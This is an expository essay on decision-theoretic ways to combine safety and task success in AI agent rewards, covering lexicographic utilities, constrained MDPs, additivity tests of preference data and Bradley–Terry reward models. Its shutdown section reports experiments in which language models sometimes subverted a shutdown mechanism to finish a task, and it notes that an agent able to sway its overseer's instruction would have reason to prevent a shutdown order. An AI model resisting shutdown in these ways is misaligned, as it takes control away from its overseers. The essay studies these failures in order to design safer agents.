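In his illustration, an agent chooses each day between work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. Working forever is worth 3.00. Playing for one day and then working forever is worth 3.20, the best of the plans he compares, and playing for two days first is worth 3.18. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But the next day it makes the same calculation and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which is worth 1.00. A coding agent could put off its safety checks in the same way if skipping them brings an immediate reward and their benefits come later.

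Pitis fixes this by letting the weights depend on the history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. In the example, the task weight has fallen to 0.35 by step 10 while the safety weight is still 1, so the agent values the task gain at 0.70 and the safety loss at 1, and refuses the trade as planned. This adds only one number per objective to the state. The theorem does not determine the discount factor for the combined value, and Pitis treats that choice as a value judgment that cannot be settled mathematically.

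The remedy has a drawback in long runs. By step 50 the task weight is about 0.005, so a gain would have to be about 194 to offset a harm of 1. The agent keeps following the priorities of step 0 even though people may no longer hold them. Pitis takes this objection seriously and proposes a compromise in which each update mixes a share of the original weights back in. If that share is 5%, the task weight in the example settles near 0.34 instead of falling to zero, and a gain has to be about 2.9 times the harm to offset it. However, the agent then no longer keeps exactly to its original plan.

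Using one discount factor for both objectives is simpler, and Pitis's impossibility result then does not apply. The designer who wants the bug fixed soon can subtract a small penalty from the agent's reward at every step. By step 10, the agent has received ten penalties whether or not it accepts the trade, so they don't change how accepting ranks against refusing between the start of the run and the moment of decision.

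## What if safety must come first or stay within a limit?

With an additive reward, enough task success makes up for any safety violation. A designer may reject that tradeoff. She may want the agent to put safety first and use task success only to break ties, or she may tolerate a certain amount of harm and no more. These two preferences violate different conditions for measuring safety and task success on one reward scale.

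### Safety first among sure outcomes

Treat the levels s and t as numbers, with higher being better. A lexicographic preference ranks (s, t) above (s′, t′) if s > s′, or if s = s′ and t > t′. On the nine outcomes of the coding example, the scores f = 0, 3, 6 and g = 0, 1, 2 reproduce it:

| | t0 failed | t1 partial | t2 complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 serious violation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| s1 minor breach | 3 | 4 | 5 |
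| s2 clean | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Any safety step larger than 2, the full range of the task score, would also work. With a finite number of safety levels, this works no matter how finely the designer grades the task, because she can always keep the task score within a fixed range.

A lexicographic preference also passes every cancellation test, even on infinite sets. Take two lists of outcomes in which each level of safety and each level of task success occurs equally often, and suppose each outcome in the first list is at least as good as its partner in the second. Then no outcome in the first list is less safe than its partner. Since both lists have the same total safety, every pair ties on safety. Task success then decides each pair, and by the same argument every pair ties on that too. So none of the preferences can be strict, as the test requires.

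The trouble starts when safety varies continuously. Let s and t both range from 0 to 1, and cut the safety range into n equal steps. Each step outweighs the whole task range, because (s + 1/n, 0) beats (s, 1). If an additive scale existed, adding up the n comparisons would give

f(1) − f(0) > n[g(1) − g(0)] for every n,

and no finite numbers satisfy that. One safety difference exceeds any number of task differences, so the Archimedean condition fails. Solvability fails as well, since two outcomes tie only if they are identical. An evaluator with these preferences who tried to build a standard sequence would get stuck on the first question, because no share of tests passed at 60 MB of exposed data is exactly as good as 0% at 40 MB.

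Even a non-additive score can't reproduce the safety-first ranking when safety can take any value between 0 and 1. If some real-valued score V did, V(s, 1) would be larger than V(s, 0) for every safety level s, and the gaps between these two numbers would not overlap for different safety levels. Every gap would contain a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as safety levels. That is impossible because we can list all the fractions one after another, but not all the numbers between 0 and 1.

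### Every finite penalty accepts some risk

Most designers use a few safety levels, so the continuum may look like a technicality. Chance causes the same problem with only two levels.

The score in the table ranks all nine sure outcomes correctly. A clean failure scores 6. An attempt that always completes the task but leaks the passwords with probability p averages 8(1 − p) + 2p = 8 − 6p, which is more than 6 whenever p is below one third. An agent trained on this score would therefore accept almost a one-in-three chance of a leak to complete the task.

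A larger safety weight lowers the violation probability that the agent will accept, but no finite weight lowers it to zero. If the penalty for a violation is 1,000 and the task gain is 10, the agent accepts the risk whenever 10 − 1,000p > 0, which means any violation probability p below 1%. At 0.9%, a thousand runs would produce about nine violations and still yield a net reward of about 1,000. Raising the penalty to a million lowers the threshold to 0.001%.

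In each case the threshold is the gain divided by the penalty, so it rises with the gain. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold is a 1% risk for an ordinary task worth 10 and a 10% risk for a task worth 100. That is fine if the designer accepts those risks, but if she chose 1,000 because it sounded prohibitive, she hasn't set a maximum risk unless she also limits how much a task can be worth.

### Two numbers instead of one

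Strict priority for safety breaks only one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, continuity. Hausner (1954) worked out what remains without it. As Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the theorem, preferences among lotteries are complete, transitive and satisfy lottery independence exactly when each outcome has a list of utilities

u = (u₁, u₂, …, u_d)

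such that the designer compares lotteries by their average u₁, then by their average u₂ if those tie, and so on. A list of length one is the ordinary case, in which continuity holds. Hausner's original version also allows infinitely long lists.

In *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Fishburn (1971) gave a more direct derivation that shows where the levels come from. He sorted the gaps between lotteries into classes. Roughly, gaps in the same class can be traded off against each other, while a gap in a higher class outweighs any gap in a lower one. Each class becomes one entry in the list.

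The theorem also covers uniqueness. With two utilities, the permitted changes are

u₁* = αu₁ + β and u₂* = γu₂ + κu₁ + δ,

where α and γ are positive and the other constants can be anything. The two units are now separate. Unlike on an additive scale, the designer can multiply the task utility alone by ten and no choice changes. So she can measure safety, and she can measure task success among equally safe options, but no amount of one equals any amount of the other.

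Hausner's theorem leaves open how many utilities a designer needs. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom that leads to exactly two. Pick a critically unsafe outcome o†, and call every outcome that isn't exactly as bad as o† safe. Their axiom, Safety First, requires that for all lotteries p and q over safe outcomes and every ε > 0,

ε o† + (1 − ε) p is worse than q.

The designer prefers q to any mixture of p and o† that has any chance of o†, however small, no matter how good p is or how bad q is. This violates continuity, which requires that if p is better than q, some mixture of p and o† is exactly as good as q. Every mixture with any chance of o† is worse than q, and p on its own is better, so no mixture is exactly as good as q.

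To see how such a designer compares policies, suppose policy A leaks passwords in 1% of runs and policy B in 2%. Both contain a 1% chance of a leak, and lottery independence lets her cancel it. What remains of A is safe, while what remains of B still has a 1-in-99 chance of a leak, so A wins whatever either policy achieves on the task. If both leaked in 1% of runs, the leaks would cancel completely and only the safe runs would matter. If continuity holds among safe lotteries, the utility is therefore

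u(o) = (0, v(o)) for a safe outcome, and (−1, 0) for o† or anything exactly as bad,

where v is an ordinary utility. Averaged over a policy's runs, the safety part is minus the probability of a violation. The task part is the average of v with violations counted as zero. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* proves a similar theorem, with continuity on one set of lotteries and an absolute priority outside it, and extends it to incomplete preferences.

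In the coding example, o† would be a serious violation. Minor breaches then count as safe in the axiom's sense, and v can weigh them against task success with an ordinary sum. But all serious violations are equally bad, whether or not the agent fixed the bug. The gate in OpenAI's safe-completion reward produced the same three-way tie, which breaks preferential independence. A designer who prefers a leak with a fix to a leak without one needs Hausner's general theorem instead.

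Written policies for AI models also combine firm boundaries with weighing values. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI (2026) sets firm boundaries for its models and asks them to serve what people value within those boundaries. Harm minimisation is one of the five values that guide the models.

### Safety first over a whole run

Shakerinava and colleagues extend the result to sequences of events by adding memorylessness, the condition that past events don't change how the designer ranks futures. If event e is safe and doesn't end the run, and τ is what follows, then

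u(e·τ) = ( u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) r(e) + γ(e) u₂(τ) ).

Since u₁(τ) is minus the probability of a later violation, 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. A step worth 2 therefore counts as only 1.8 if it is followed by a violation with 10% probability. After a violation, nothing the agent does changes the value of the run.

An agent with such a goal has to track two values in each state, but its best policy need not be more complicated. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, as with ordinary rewards, some policy is best from every starting state, chooses its actions without randomising, and depends only on the current state.

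The proof assumes that each part of the utility is multiplied by a factor below 1 at every step, like a discounted reward. Under Safety First, the factor for the safety part is exactly 1, because a violation late in the run is as bad as an early one. So the theorem as stated doesn't cover the case that motivates the paper. For runs of limited length, this gap is easy to fill by working backward from the last step. The designer can always find a best action in each state without randomising, although it may depend on how many steps are left.

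### When every action carries some risk

Exact ties in risk are rare. If one policy has a 0.1000% chance of a violation and another a 0.1001% chance, a safety-first agent takes the safer one, even if it completes no tasks and the other completes them all. Benavoli and colleagues describe a robot sent to fetch coffee by car. Driving always has some chance of killing a person, so a robot that gives "do not kill" strict priority may refuse to drive at all. In practice, the agent would also have to estimate the risks. A thousand test runs cannot distinguish 0.1000% from 0.1001%, so noise in the estimates would often determine which policy the agent chooses.

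One reply is to allow some slack. Among the policies whose risk is close enough to the lowest available, the agent picks the one that does best on the task. Shakerinava and colleagues cite an algorithm of this kind from 2015, by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib. The agent then gets some work done, but its choices no longer come from a ranking. Suppose the slack is half a percentage point:

| Policy | Risk of a violation | Task value |
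|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 2 |
| B | 1.4% | 6 |
| C | 1.8% | 8 |

If only B and C are available, both are within the slack and the agent picks C. If A is also available, C is too far from the safest policy and the agent picks B. Adding A, which the agent doesn't choose, reverses its choice between B and C, and this can't happen if the agent follows a single fixed ranking. In pairwise comparisons, C beats B, B beats A, and A beats C, which is the same cycle that the evaluator with the noisy safety scanner had.

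A fixed threshold avoids this. The designer could treat every risk below one in a million as zero, whatever other options are available. But she has to specify whether the threshold applies to each action or to the whole run. An agent that takes a thousand actions, each with a risk just under one in a million, has about a 0.1% chance of a violation over the run. A threshold also violates lottery independence in the same way as the other limits discussed below.

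Shakerinava and colleagues recommend lexicographic objectives only where the designer accepts no trade-off, and concede that such cases "may be less common in practice". This seems right for most of what a coding agent does, since nobody would give up all useful work to reduce the chance of an edit to the wrong file from 0.1001% to 0.1000%.

### Obeying a shutdown instruction

Benavoli and colleagues think they have found a case where strict priority does make sense. They cite experiments from 2025 in which several language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Their model describes each act as a pair (a, x), where a is 1 if the agent shuts down and 0 if it keeps running, and x is what it does about the task. The person's instruction a* is also 1 or 0. They ask for three things:

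- When the person says to shut down, the agent never blocks the shutdown.
- When the person says to keep running, the agent never causes a shutdown.
- Preferences about shutting down don't depend on the task, and preferences about the task don't depend on shutting down.

The last requirement is preferential independence. Together with a weak order and a finite set of task acts, it implies an additive utility, ν(a, x) = ν₁(a) + ν₂(x).

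If their requirement means only preferential independence, the derivation depends on the shutdown attribute having two levels, in which case the earlier proof for two safety levels applies unchanged. If there is also a "pause" level between running and shutting down, and there are three or more possible task acts, the six non-additive rankings of a three-by-three table become counterexamples. Larger tables allow new kinds of non-additive rankings. Ng (2023), in *A Basic Set of Cancellation Violating Sequences for Finite Two-Dimensional Non-Additive Measurement*, needed 410 patterns to detect all the strict five-by-five rankings that are non-additive even though every smaller table inside them is additive.

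Benavoli and colleagues cite Fishburn's 1970 book for the exact definition of their independence condition. If they mean the full cancellation condition, the lemma holds for any number of levels, but the condition is then much stronger than their plain description of it. They also state that the utility is unique up to a positive linear transformation, which is false for many small tables. In the earlier example with three safety levels and a pass-or-fail task, the middle safety score could vary. Neither problem affects their main argument, which requires only some additive utility with two shutdown levels.

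Let d be the largest difference in ν₂ between any two task acts. The designer needs ν₁(1) − ν₁(0) > d to guarantee that the agent never blocks a shutdown, whatever it could achieve by staying on, and ν₁(0) − ν₁(1) > d to guarantee that it never causes one. No fixed ν₁ can satisfy both conditions. With a fixed ν₁, the agent favours the same setting whatever the person says, so ν₁ has to depend on the instruction.

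The designer can repair this by giving the agent a bonus γ, larger than d, for doing what the person said. This replaces the attribute "shut down or not" with "obeyed or not". But a finite bonus works only when little task reward is at stake. Suppose one task is worth at most 10 and the bonus is 15. With one task at stake, the agent obeys. With two, it can gain up to 20 by defying the person, so it may defy her. For k tasks the bonus has to exceed 10k, and no finite bonus is large enough for every k. If the bonus is infinite, the agent is safe but useless, because every obedient act scores infinity and the agent cannot tell good work from bad.

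Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic pair:

ν(a, x | a*) = ( 1 if a = a*, otherwise 0; ν₂(x) ).

The agent compares acts first by obedience, then uses task value to choose among equally obedient ones. This works for any number of tasks. If the designer can cap the total task value, a large finite bonus for obedience could also work, as long as the agent is certain which acts count as obeying. Once there is some chance that an act will interfere with a shutdown, an agent with the finite bonus will again accept small risks of interference.

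They recommend building in the obedience part and learning only ν₂ from data. If the preference data leave out the instruction, a model trained on them will learn to favour whichever setting people chose more often. They also argue that shutdown avoids most of the problems with tiny risks, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot.

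The model's main weakness is that it assumes the agent can't influence the person's instruction. An agent that can influence it can get full marks for obedience under either instruction, so it prefers the one that gives it more task value. If it gets more done while running, it has a reason to prevent the person from ordering a shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, and mention Thornley's observation that an agent might accept a loss now to be able to manipulate the button later.

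### A limit on average harm

A designer who accepts some harm but wants to cap it can use a constrained decision process, usually called a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a separate cost and a limit b to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem:

maximise E[ Σₖ γᵏ rₖ ] subject to E[ Σₖ γᵏ cₖ ] ≤ b.

Here rₖ and cₖ are the reward and cost at step k, and γ is the discount factor. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) set up language-model training this way, maximising helpfulness while requiring average harmlessness to meet a minimum level. This is the same problem with the sign of the cost reversed.

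The smallest example has one state, one step and two actions. The safe action has task value 0 and cost 0, the risky action has task value 1 and cost 1, and the limit on average cost is 0.5. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its average task value and average cost are both p. The best policy within the limit therefore takes each action half the time.

A single reward, task value minus λ times cost, cannot guarantee the same behaviour. Its average is p(1 − λ), so the agent always takes the risky action if λ is below 1 and never does if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, every p scores zero, so the even mixture scores the same as a policy that violates the limit on every run. This is a simple case of Skalse and Abate's result that a Markov reward cannot capture a goal with a limit.

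The weight λ is still useful. The Lagrangian subtracts λ times any cost above the limit and adds λ times any amount below it: p − λ(p − ½). For a given λ, its maximum over p is 1 − λ/2 if λ is at most 1, and λ/2 if λ is larger. The lowest of these maximums is ½, at λ = 1, which is also the task value of the best policy within the limit. So the method finds the right weight and the right value, but the weight alone doesn't identify the policy. Liu and colleagues rely on a general theorem of this kind, which requires that some policy have a cost strictly below the limit. Their algorithms raise λ when safety falls short and lower it otherwise, so the agent never trains on one fixed reward.

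### What a limit does to preferences about chance

Anything within the limit beats anything over it, so the safe action S beats the risky action R. Mixing S half and half with itself gives S, which has task value 0. Mixing R half and half with S gives M, which has task value ½ and just meets the limit, so M beats S. Mixing both options with the same thing has reversed the preference, which violates lottery independence.

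Continuity also fails. M is better than S and S is better than R, so continuity requires some mixture of M and R to be exactly as good as S. But M is already at the limit, so any mixture that includes some R exceeds it and is worse than S, while M alone is better than S. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also finds that limits on average cost can break both conditions.

| Rule | Chance of the risky action | Conditions broken |
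|---|---|---|
| Task value minus λ × cost | 1 if λ < 1, 0 if λ > 1, anything if λ = 1 | None |
| Safety first | 0 | Continuity |
| Average cost at most 0.5 | ½ | Continuity and lottery independence |

The agent tosses a coin because lottery independence fails. If independence held, a mixture could never be better than the best option in it, so the agent would have no need to randomise. Here the mixture M is better than both S and R.

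A limit can also make the right action in one state depend on what might have happened elsewhere. Suppose half of all runs start in the state just described, and half start in another where the risky action uses the same amount of the allowance but is worth 2. The best policy uses the whole allowance in the more valuable state and always takes the safe action in the other. If every run started in the less valuable state, the agent should toss the coin there, even though the state itself is the same. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that a lexicographic goal avoids this under the assumptions of their theorem.

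A limit of zero risk and a lexicographic goal that puts safety first lead to the same choice, provided some policy has no risk. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach a target past an unsafe region. Under either approach, the agent goes around the region, while a penalty or a looser limit lets it cut through to save distance. When every policy carries some risk, none meets the zero limit, but the lexicographic goal still selects the safest.

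Comparisons between runs can show how much safer one run is than another, but not whether either is within a limit. An additive scale doesn't fix the zero of the safety score, and a limit needs a definite position on that score. Liu and colleagues therefore also ask evaluators whether a single run is harmful or harmless. They treat each answer as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, and use the share of "harmless" answers to estimate how far the policy is from the limit. They have to assume that they already know how that share changes with distance from the limit.

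## How can preference data be tested for an additive scale?

A designer can check whether evaluators' preferences fit an additive scale before training on them. The check requires comparisons that cover the whole grid of outcomes and a way to tell a real violation of additivity from a careless answer.

### Collecting the comparisons

The analyst first fixes the attributes and their levels, because almost any ranking can look additive if she redefines the attributes afterwards. One group of raters then uses written definitions to give each run a safety level and a task level. A second group compares whole runs. If the same people did both, they might rate the runs they liked as safer, and this bias would make the ratings agree with the preferences.

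For the coding agent's nine outcomes, each evaluator judges all 36 pairs:

| Pairs | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Same level on one attribute | 18 | Test preferential independence |
| One run better on both attributes | 9 | Show how often evaluators slip |
| One run safer, the other more successful | 9 | Test double cancellation |

Evaluators should be free to answer "equal" or "cannot compare". Each pair should come up several times, with the sides swapped and other pairs in between, so that the designer can see how consistent the answers are. She then runs three tests in order:

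1. Transitivity. A stable cycle among any three outcomes rules out every single score, additive or not.
2. Preferential independence. If the task levels change places from one safety level to another, a single score may still exist, but it cannot be a sum. She can redescribe the attributes or use a gate.
3. Double cancellation. A violation rules out a sum and also Keeney's multiplicative utility. A score that rises with both attributes is still possible.

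Each test relies on the data having passed the previous one. For example, it makes little sense to compare the step from t0 to t1 with a safety step if t1 is better than t0 in clean runs but worse in others.

If an evaluator passes the first two tests and reports no ties, three of the nine trade-offs determine whether she passes the third, double cancellation: (s0, t1) against (s1, t0), (s1, t2) against (s2, t1), and (s0, t2) against (s2, t0). She fails if she favours task success in both one-step trade-offs and safety in the two-step one, or the reverse. These three comparisons should therefore be repeated the most. With more levels of safety or task success, the designer checks every three-by-three table inside the grid, then runs the linear programme to find contradictions that involve more comparisons.

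### How much one passed table is worth

Passing the test on one table is weak evidence for an additive scale, because only 6 of the 42 possible rankings fail. In another 20, the one-step trade-offs point in opposite directions, so the condition allows either direction for the two-step trade-off.

Suppose the alternative to an additive scale is that the evaluator's ranking is drawn at random from the 42. Additive preferences always pass, and a random draw passes 36 times in 42, so a pass multiplies the odds in favour of additivity by only 42/36, or 1.17. If twenty evaluators passed independently, the factor would be about 22. Adding a fourth level to each attribute is more efficient. A random four-by-four ranking is additive 28% of the time, so one pass of the linear programme multiplies the odds by 3.6. This is about the same factor as eight evaluators passing with the smaller table, but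 it takes 120 comparisons instead of 288.

These figures depend on the rival hypothesis. If the designer suspects that an evaluator accepts small compromises but refuses large ones, one table without errors would be enough to decide between the two hypotheses, because such preferences always fail the test.

### Why a raw count of violations misleads

Answers contain errors. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were shown a comparison again, they made the same choice 68% of the time. If each answer independently matches a person's real preference with probability p, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p = 0.8.

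Apply that error rate to the three decisive trade-offs. An evaluator who really favours task success in all three fits a sum, but her answers will show a violation with probability

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p) = 0.16.

An evaluator whose real preferences violate the condition will show a violation with probability p³ + (1 − p)³ = 0.52. So one additive evaluator in six appears to fail, and almost half of the real violators appear to pass. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer helps:

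| Real preferences | Violation appears, one answer per pair | Violation appears, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 16% | 5% |
| Violate double cancellation | 52% | 84% |

The improvement depends on independent errors. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, mistake included.

Errors can be common even when one option is plainly better. *The exchangeable multinomial model as an approach to testing deterministic axioms* (Karabatsos, 2005) reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people priced several gambles. One gamble offered a 20% chance of $96 and otherwise nothing, and another offered the same chance of $96 and otherwise $6. Only 15 of the 31 priced the second gamble higher. This is a reason to have evaluators compare runs side by side rather than score them one at a time.

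Karabatsos handles error by testing the hypothesis that at least a given share of people, say 95%, would conform to a condition. He classes each person's answers as conforming or violating, then calculates the Bayes factor, which is the factor by which the data change the odds that the hypothesis is true. He rejects the hypothesis if the Bayes factor is below one tenth.

He tried this on double cancellation with word-recall results for 109 people. He says the results come from an experiment, but his table headings call them simulated. The condition held for 88 people. The odds that at least 75% of people conform rose ninefold, while he could reject a conforming share of 95%. He calls this moderate support, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because only two of the eight possible answer patterns violate the condition. If all eight were equally likely, people would conform 75% of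 the time.

Karabatsos's transitivity test has the same problem. Fourteen cancer patients compared three symptoms in pairs, choosing which of the two they would rather learn about, and 12 of them gave answers without a cycle. Karabatsos could not reject the hypothesis that 95% of patients would do so. But someone who flips a coin for each pair also avoids a cycle 75% of the time, and in a group of 14 coin-flippers, at least 12 would avoid one 28% of the time.

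Another approach treats the probability of each choice as unknown and tests whether these probabilities satisfy the required inequalities. A computer draws many sets of probabilities, first without the data and then taking the data into account, and calculates the share that satisfies the inequalities each time. The Bayes factor is the second share divided by the first, so it cannot be large when most sets drawn without the data already satisfy the inequalities. *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2018) points out that the factor is also smaller when the observed choices only just satisfy them. Its analysis of 30 people's choices across three sets of gambles (90 data sets) took 54 minutes, so computing time is a minor obstacle.

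*Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2014) improves an earlier Bayesian method for testing tables of yes-or-no answers. The improved method estimates the true share of "yes" answers in each cell while forcing the estimates to obey the cancellation conditions, and flags cells where the observed share lies outside the plausible range. Domingue's software, *ConjointChecks* (Domingue, 2024), applies the method to a sample of three-by-three tables, or to all those made of adjacent rows and columns, with a 95% range by default. A designer could use it if she asked many evaluators whether each of the nine outcomes was acceptable. She would then be testing the group's acceptance rates, which need not be additive even if each evaluator's preferences are.

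Interpreting the share of flagged cells requires a benchmark. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* builds one by simulating how many violations would occur if the conditions held. With 250 respondents, the check often missed violations built into the study's data, but with 1,000 it worked quite consistently. Domingue's method covers only preferential independence and double cancellation. Karabatsos (2017), in *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood*, offers a single test of the whole series of cancellation conditions.

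### Parole records and intelligence tests

The most detailed counts come from test items, not preferences. The Rasch model, which psychologists use to score tests, assumes that

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b,

where p is the probability that a person gets an item right, a is the person's ability and b is the item's easiness. If the model holds, the table of probabilities has an additive scale. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, looked for violations in two data sets. One covered nine yes-or-no items that the US parole board used to predict how released prisoners would do, such as having no history of opiate or barbiturate use. The other came from an intelligence test given to Danish military recruits. They grouped people by total score, worked out the share of each group with a point on each item, and checked every three-by-three table.

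| | Parole items | Intelligence test |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 490 | 1,094 |
| Grid | 8 score groups × 9 items | 13 score groups × 7 sets of items |
| Three-by-three tables | 4,704 | 10,010 |
| Tables where the premises held | 2,916 | 5,586 |
| Violations | 690 (24%) | 625 (11%) |

Perline and colleagues could not attach a significance level to these rates, so they compared them with the rates in an earlier study of loudness, which ranged from 0.2% to 2.6%. The 42 rankings provide another comparison. The premises of double cancellation hold in 22 of them, and 6 of those 22, or 27%, violate it. The parole items therefore violated double cancellation almost as often as random rankings would, while the intelligence test violated it clearly less often. This comparison is rough because it assumes no ties and full preferential independence, and neither data set meets both assumptions.

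The parole items fail the earlier test badly. Among people with a total score of 2, 21% had the point for being at least 18 at their first commitment, compared with 64% for having no drug history. Among those with a score of 6, the shares were 97% and 78%, so the ranking of the two items depends on the score group. Sampling error is large in some cells because the lowest group had only 15 people, but these two groups had 47 and 86. An analyst who skipped this test and went straight to double cancellation would count hundreds of violations but miss the simpler failure.

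The violation rates also depend on which tests are counted in the denominator. Double cancellation can run in two directions across a table, and one of them holds almost automatically when the rows and columns are in order. In that direction, only 3 of the 4,558 parole tables that could be tested failed. Pooling both directions lowers the violation rates to about 9% and 4%, which are the rates Domingue gives for the same data in his software's examples.

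The Rasch model's overall misfit statistic did not reveal the problem. It was 0.91 for the parole data, close to the expected value of 1, even though a closer check found that six of the nine items behaved differently across score groups. *Measurement Theory*, a textbook chapter, warns that a numerical model can fit very well even when the data violate the conditions for conjoint measurement.

The chapter also describes a 2026 study by Degobi and colleagues that compares three models: one that only orders people and items, one that adds the cancellation conditions, and the Rasch model. The researchers applied four statistical criteria to 45 language items from Brazil's national high school exam. With 500 students, two criteria favoured the ordering model and two favoured Rasch. With all 4,639 complete records, three favoured the ordering model. However, those three also tended to favour the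 ordering model on some long yes-or-no tests that the researchers had simulated from an additive scale, so the exam may have an additive scale that the criteria did not detect.

A test that uses lotteries has to control how they are displayed. A 5% chance of $96 plus an 85% chance of $96 is the same as a 90% chance of $96, so listing it on one line or two should not affect anyone's choice. But Karabatsos reanalysed an experiment with 124 people in which only 78 of 245 pairs of answers stayed the same when the layout changed, fewer than random choice would produce.

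### What clinicians prefer and what they rate as safe

None of these data sets pairs levels of safety with levels of task success, so they can't show whether people's or language models' preferences over the two satisfy double cancellation. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 language models. More than 700 clinicians from over 28 countries chose the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them. They also rated the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria including harmlessness and accuracy.

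For 5,162 of the comparisons, the researchers could check a clinician's choice against the same clinician's harmlessness ratings. The chosen answer was rated no higher than the other in 46.0% of these, including 4.0% where it was rated lower, so those choices gave no positive signal about harmlessness. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

The 46.0% consists mostly of ties. The two answers had equal harmlessness ratings in 42.0% of the comparisons, so something else had to decide the preference. When the ratings differed, the clinicians chose the more harmless answer 93% of the time. That figure may be too high, since the same person gave both the rating and the preference. It still suggests that the gap between preference and safety comes more from ties than from clinicians knowingly picking the more harmful answer.

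These rates fit several kinds of preference. Someone who puts safety strictly first would choose the less harmless answer only by mistake, but a few mistakes could produce the 4.0% rate. An additive scale with a large safety weight could also produce it, and so could preferences that violate double cancellation. Telling these apart would require knowing which losses of safety the clinicians accepted for which gains.

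The data set is suited to such a test because it records both the ratings and the choice. Accuracy can stand in for task success. When one answer is more harmless and the other more accurate, the chosen answer must be worse on one of the two attributes. The chosen answer was less harmless in 4.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 2.1%, so at most about 315 comparisons can be trade-offs. Five levels of each attribute allow 100 different trade-offs, which leaves an average of at most about three comparisons for each. More accurate answers also tend to be less harmful, so collecting more ordinary comparisons would add trade-offs slowly.

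A designer would have to construct the missing cases, for example by editing answers until one is safer and the other more useful. The designer would also have to hold style constant, because length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. The regression behind this result adds up weighted differences between the two answers, so it assumes an additive form and cannot test for one.

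Language models could judge a full grid hundreds of times at little cost, which would average out random errors but not systematic ones. Elhassan and colleagues cite earlier findings that language-model judges favour longer answers and are influenced by the order of the options. Swapping the order on every repetition would correct for the order bias, but a preference for length could still be mistaken for a preference about safety or task success unless the designer matched the lengths.

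## What does a reward model learn when no additive scale exists?

A designer can skip all of these tests and still get a reward model, because the standard fitting procedure turns any list of winners and losers into scores, even if the list violates every condition for an additive scale.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each option i a score uᵢ and assumes that an evaluator picks i over j with probability

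P(i beats j) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that models that score text replace the separate scores with a function r of the prompt and the response, which can also score responses that nobody has compared.

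Maximum likelihood picks the scores that make the observed answers most probable. This is the same as minimising

loss = − Σ log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ),

summed over all comparisons. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved what this produces when the model is wrong. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of evaluators who really prefer i to j, and nᵢⱼ the number of times the data compare the two. Given enough data, fitting minimises

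Σ nᵢⱼ D( pᵢⱼ ‖ σ(uᵢ − uⱼ) ), with D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly q predicts p. If some set of scores predicts every pair correctly, fitting finds it. Otherwise, fitting finds the set whose predictions are closest, giving more weight to pairs that are compared more often.

More data does not fix a model whose assumptions are wrong. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that no scores could reproduce and raised the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. With preferences that scores could reproduce, it fell from 6.9 to 2.8. They also warn that the model's assumptions may be wrong when someone writes the winning response by editing the losing one. This warning applies to designers who edit answers to create missing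 trade-offs between safety and task success.

### When the pooled answers form a cycle

No scalar reward, however flexible, can represent cyclic preferences. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the classic example of three raters, each consistent, who rank three options a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

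If evaluators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair when the true share is 67%. If they instead compare a with b and b with c 100 times each, but c with a only 10 times, the scores are 1.03 for a, 0.52 for b and 0 for c. The model then predicts that 26% of evaluators would choose c over a, although 67% do. If a and b were the rarely compared pair, b would have the highest score. The evaluators' preferences are the same in each case, so the ranking changes only because of how often each pair is compared.

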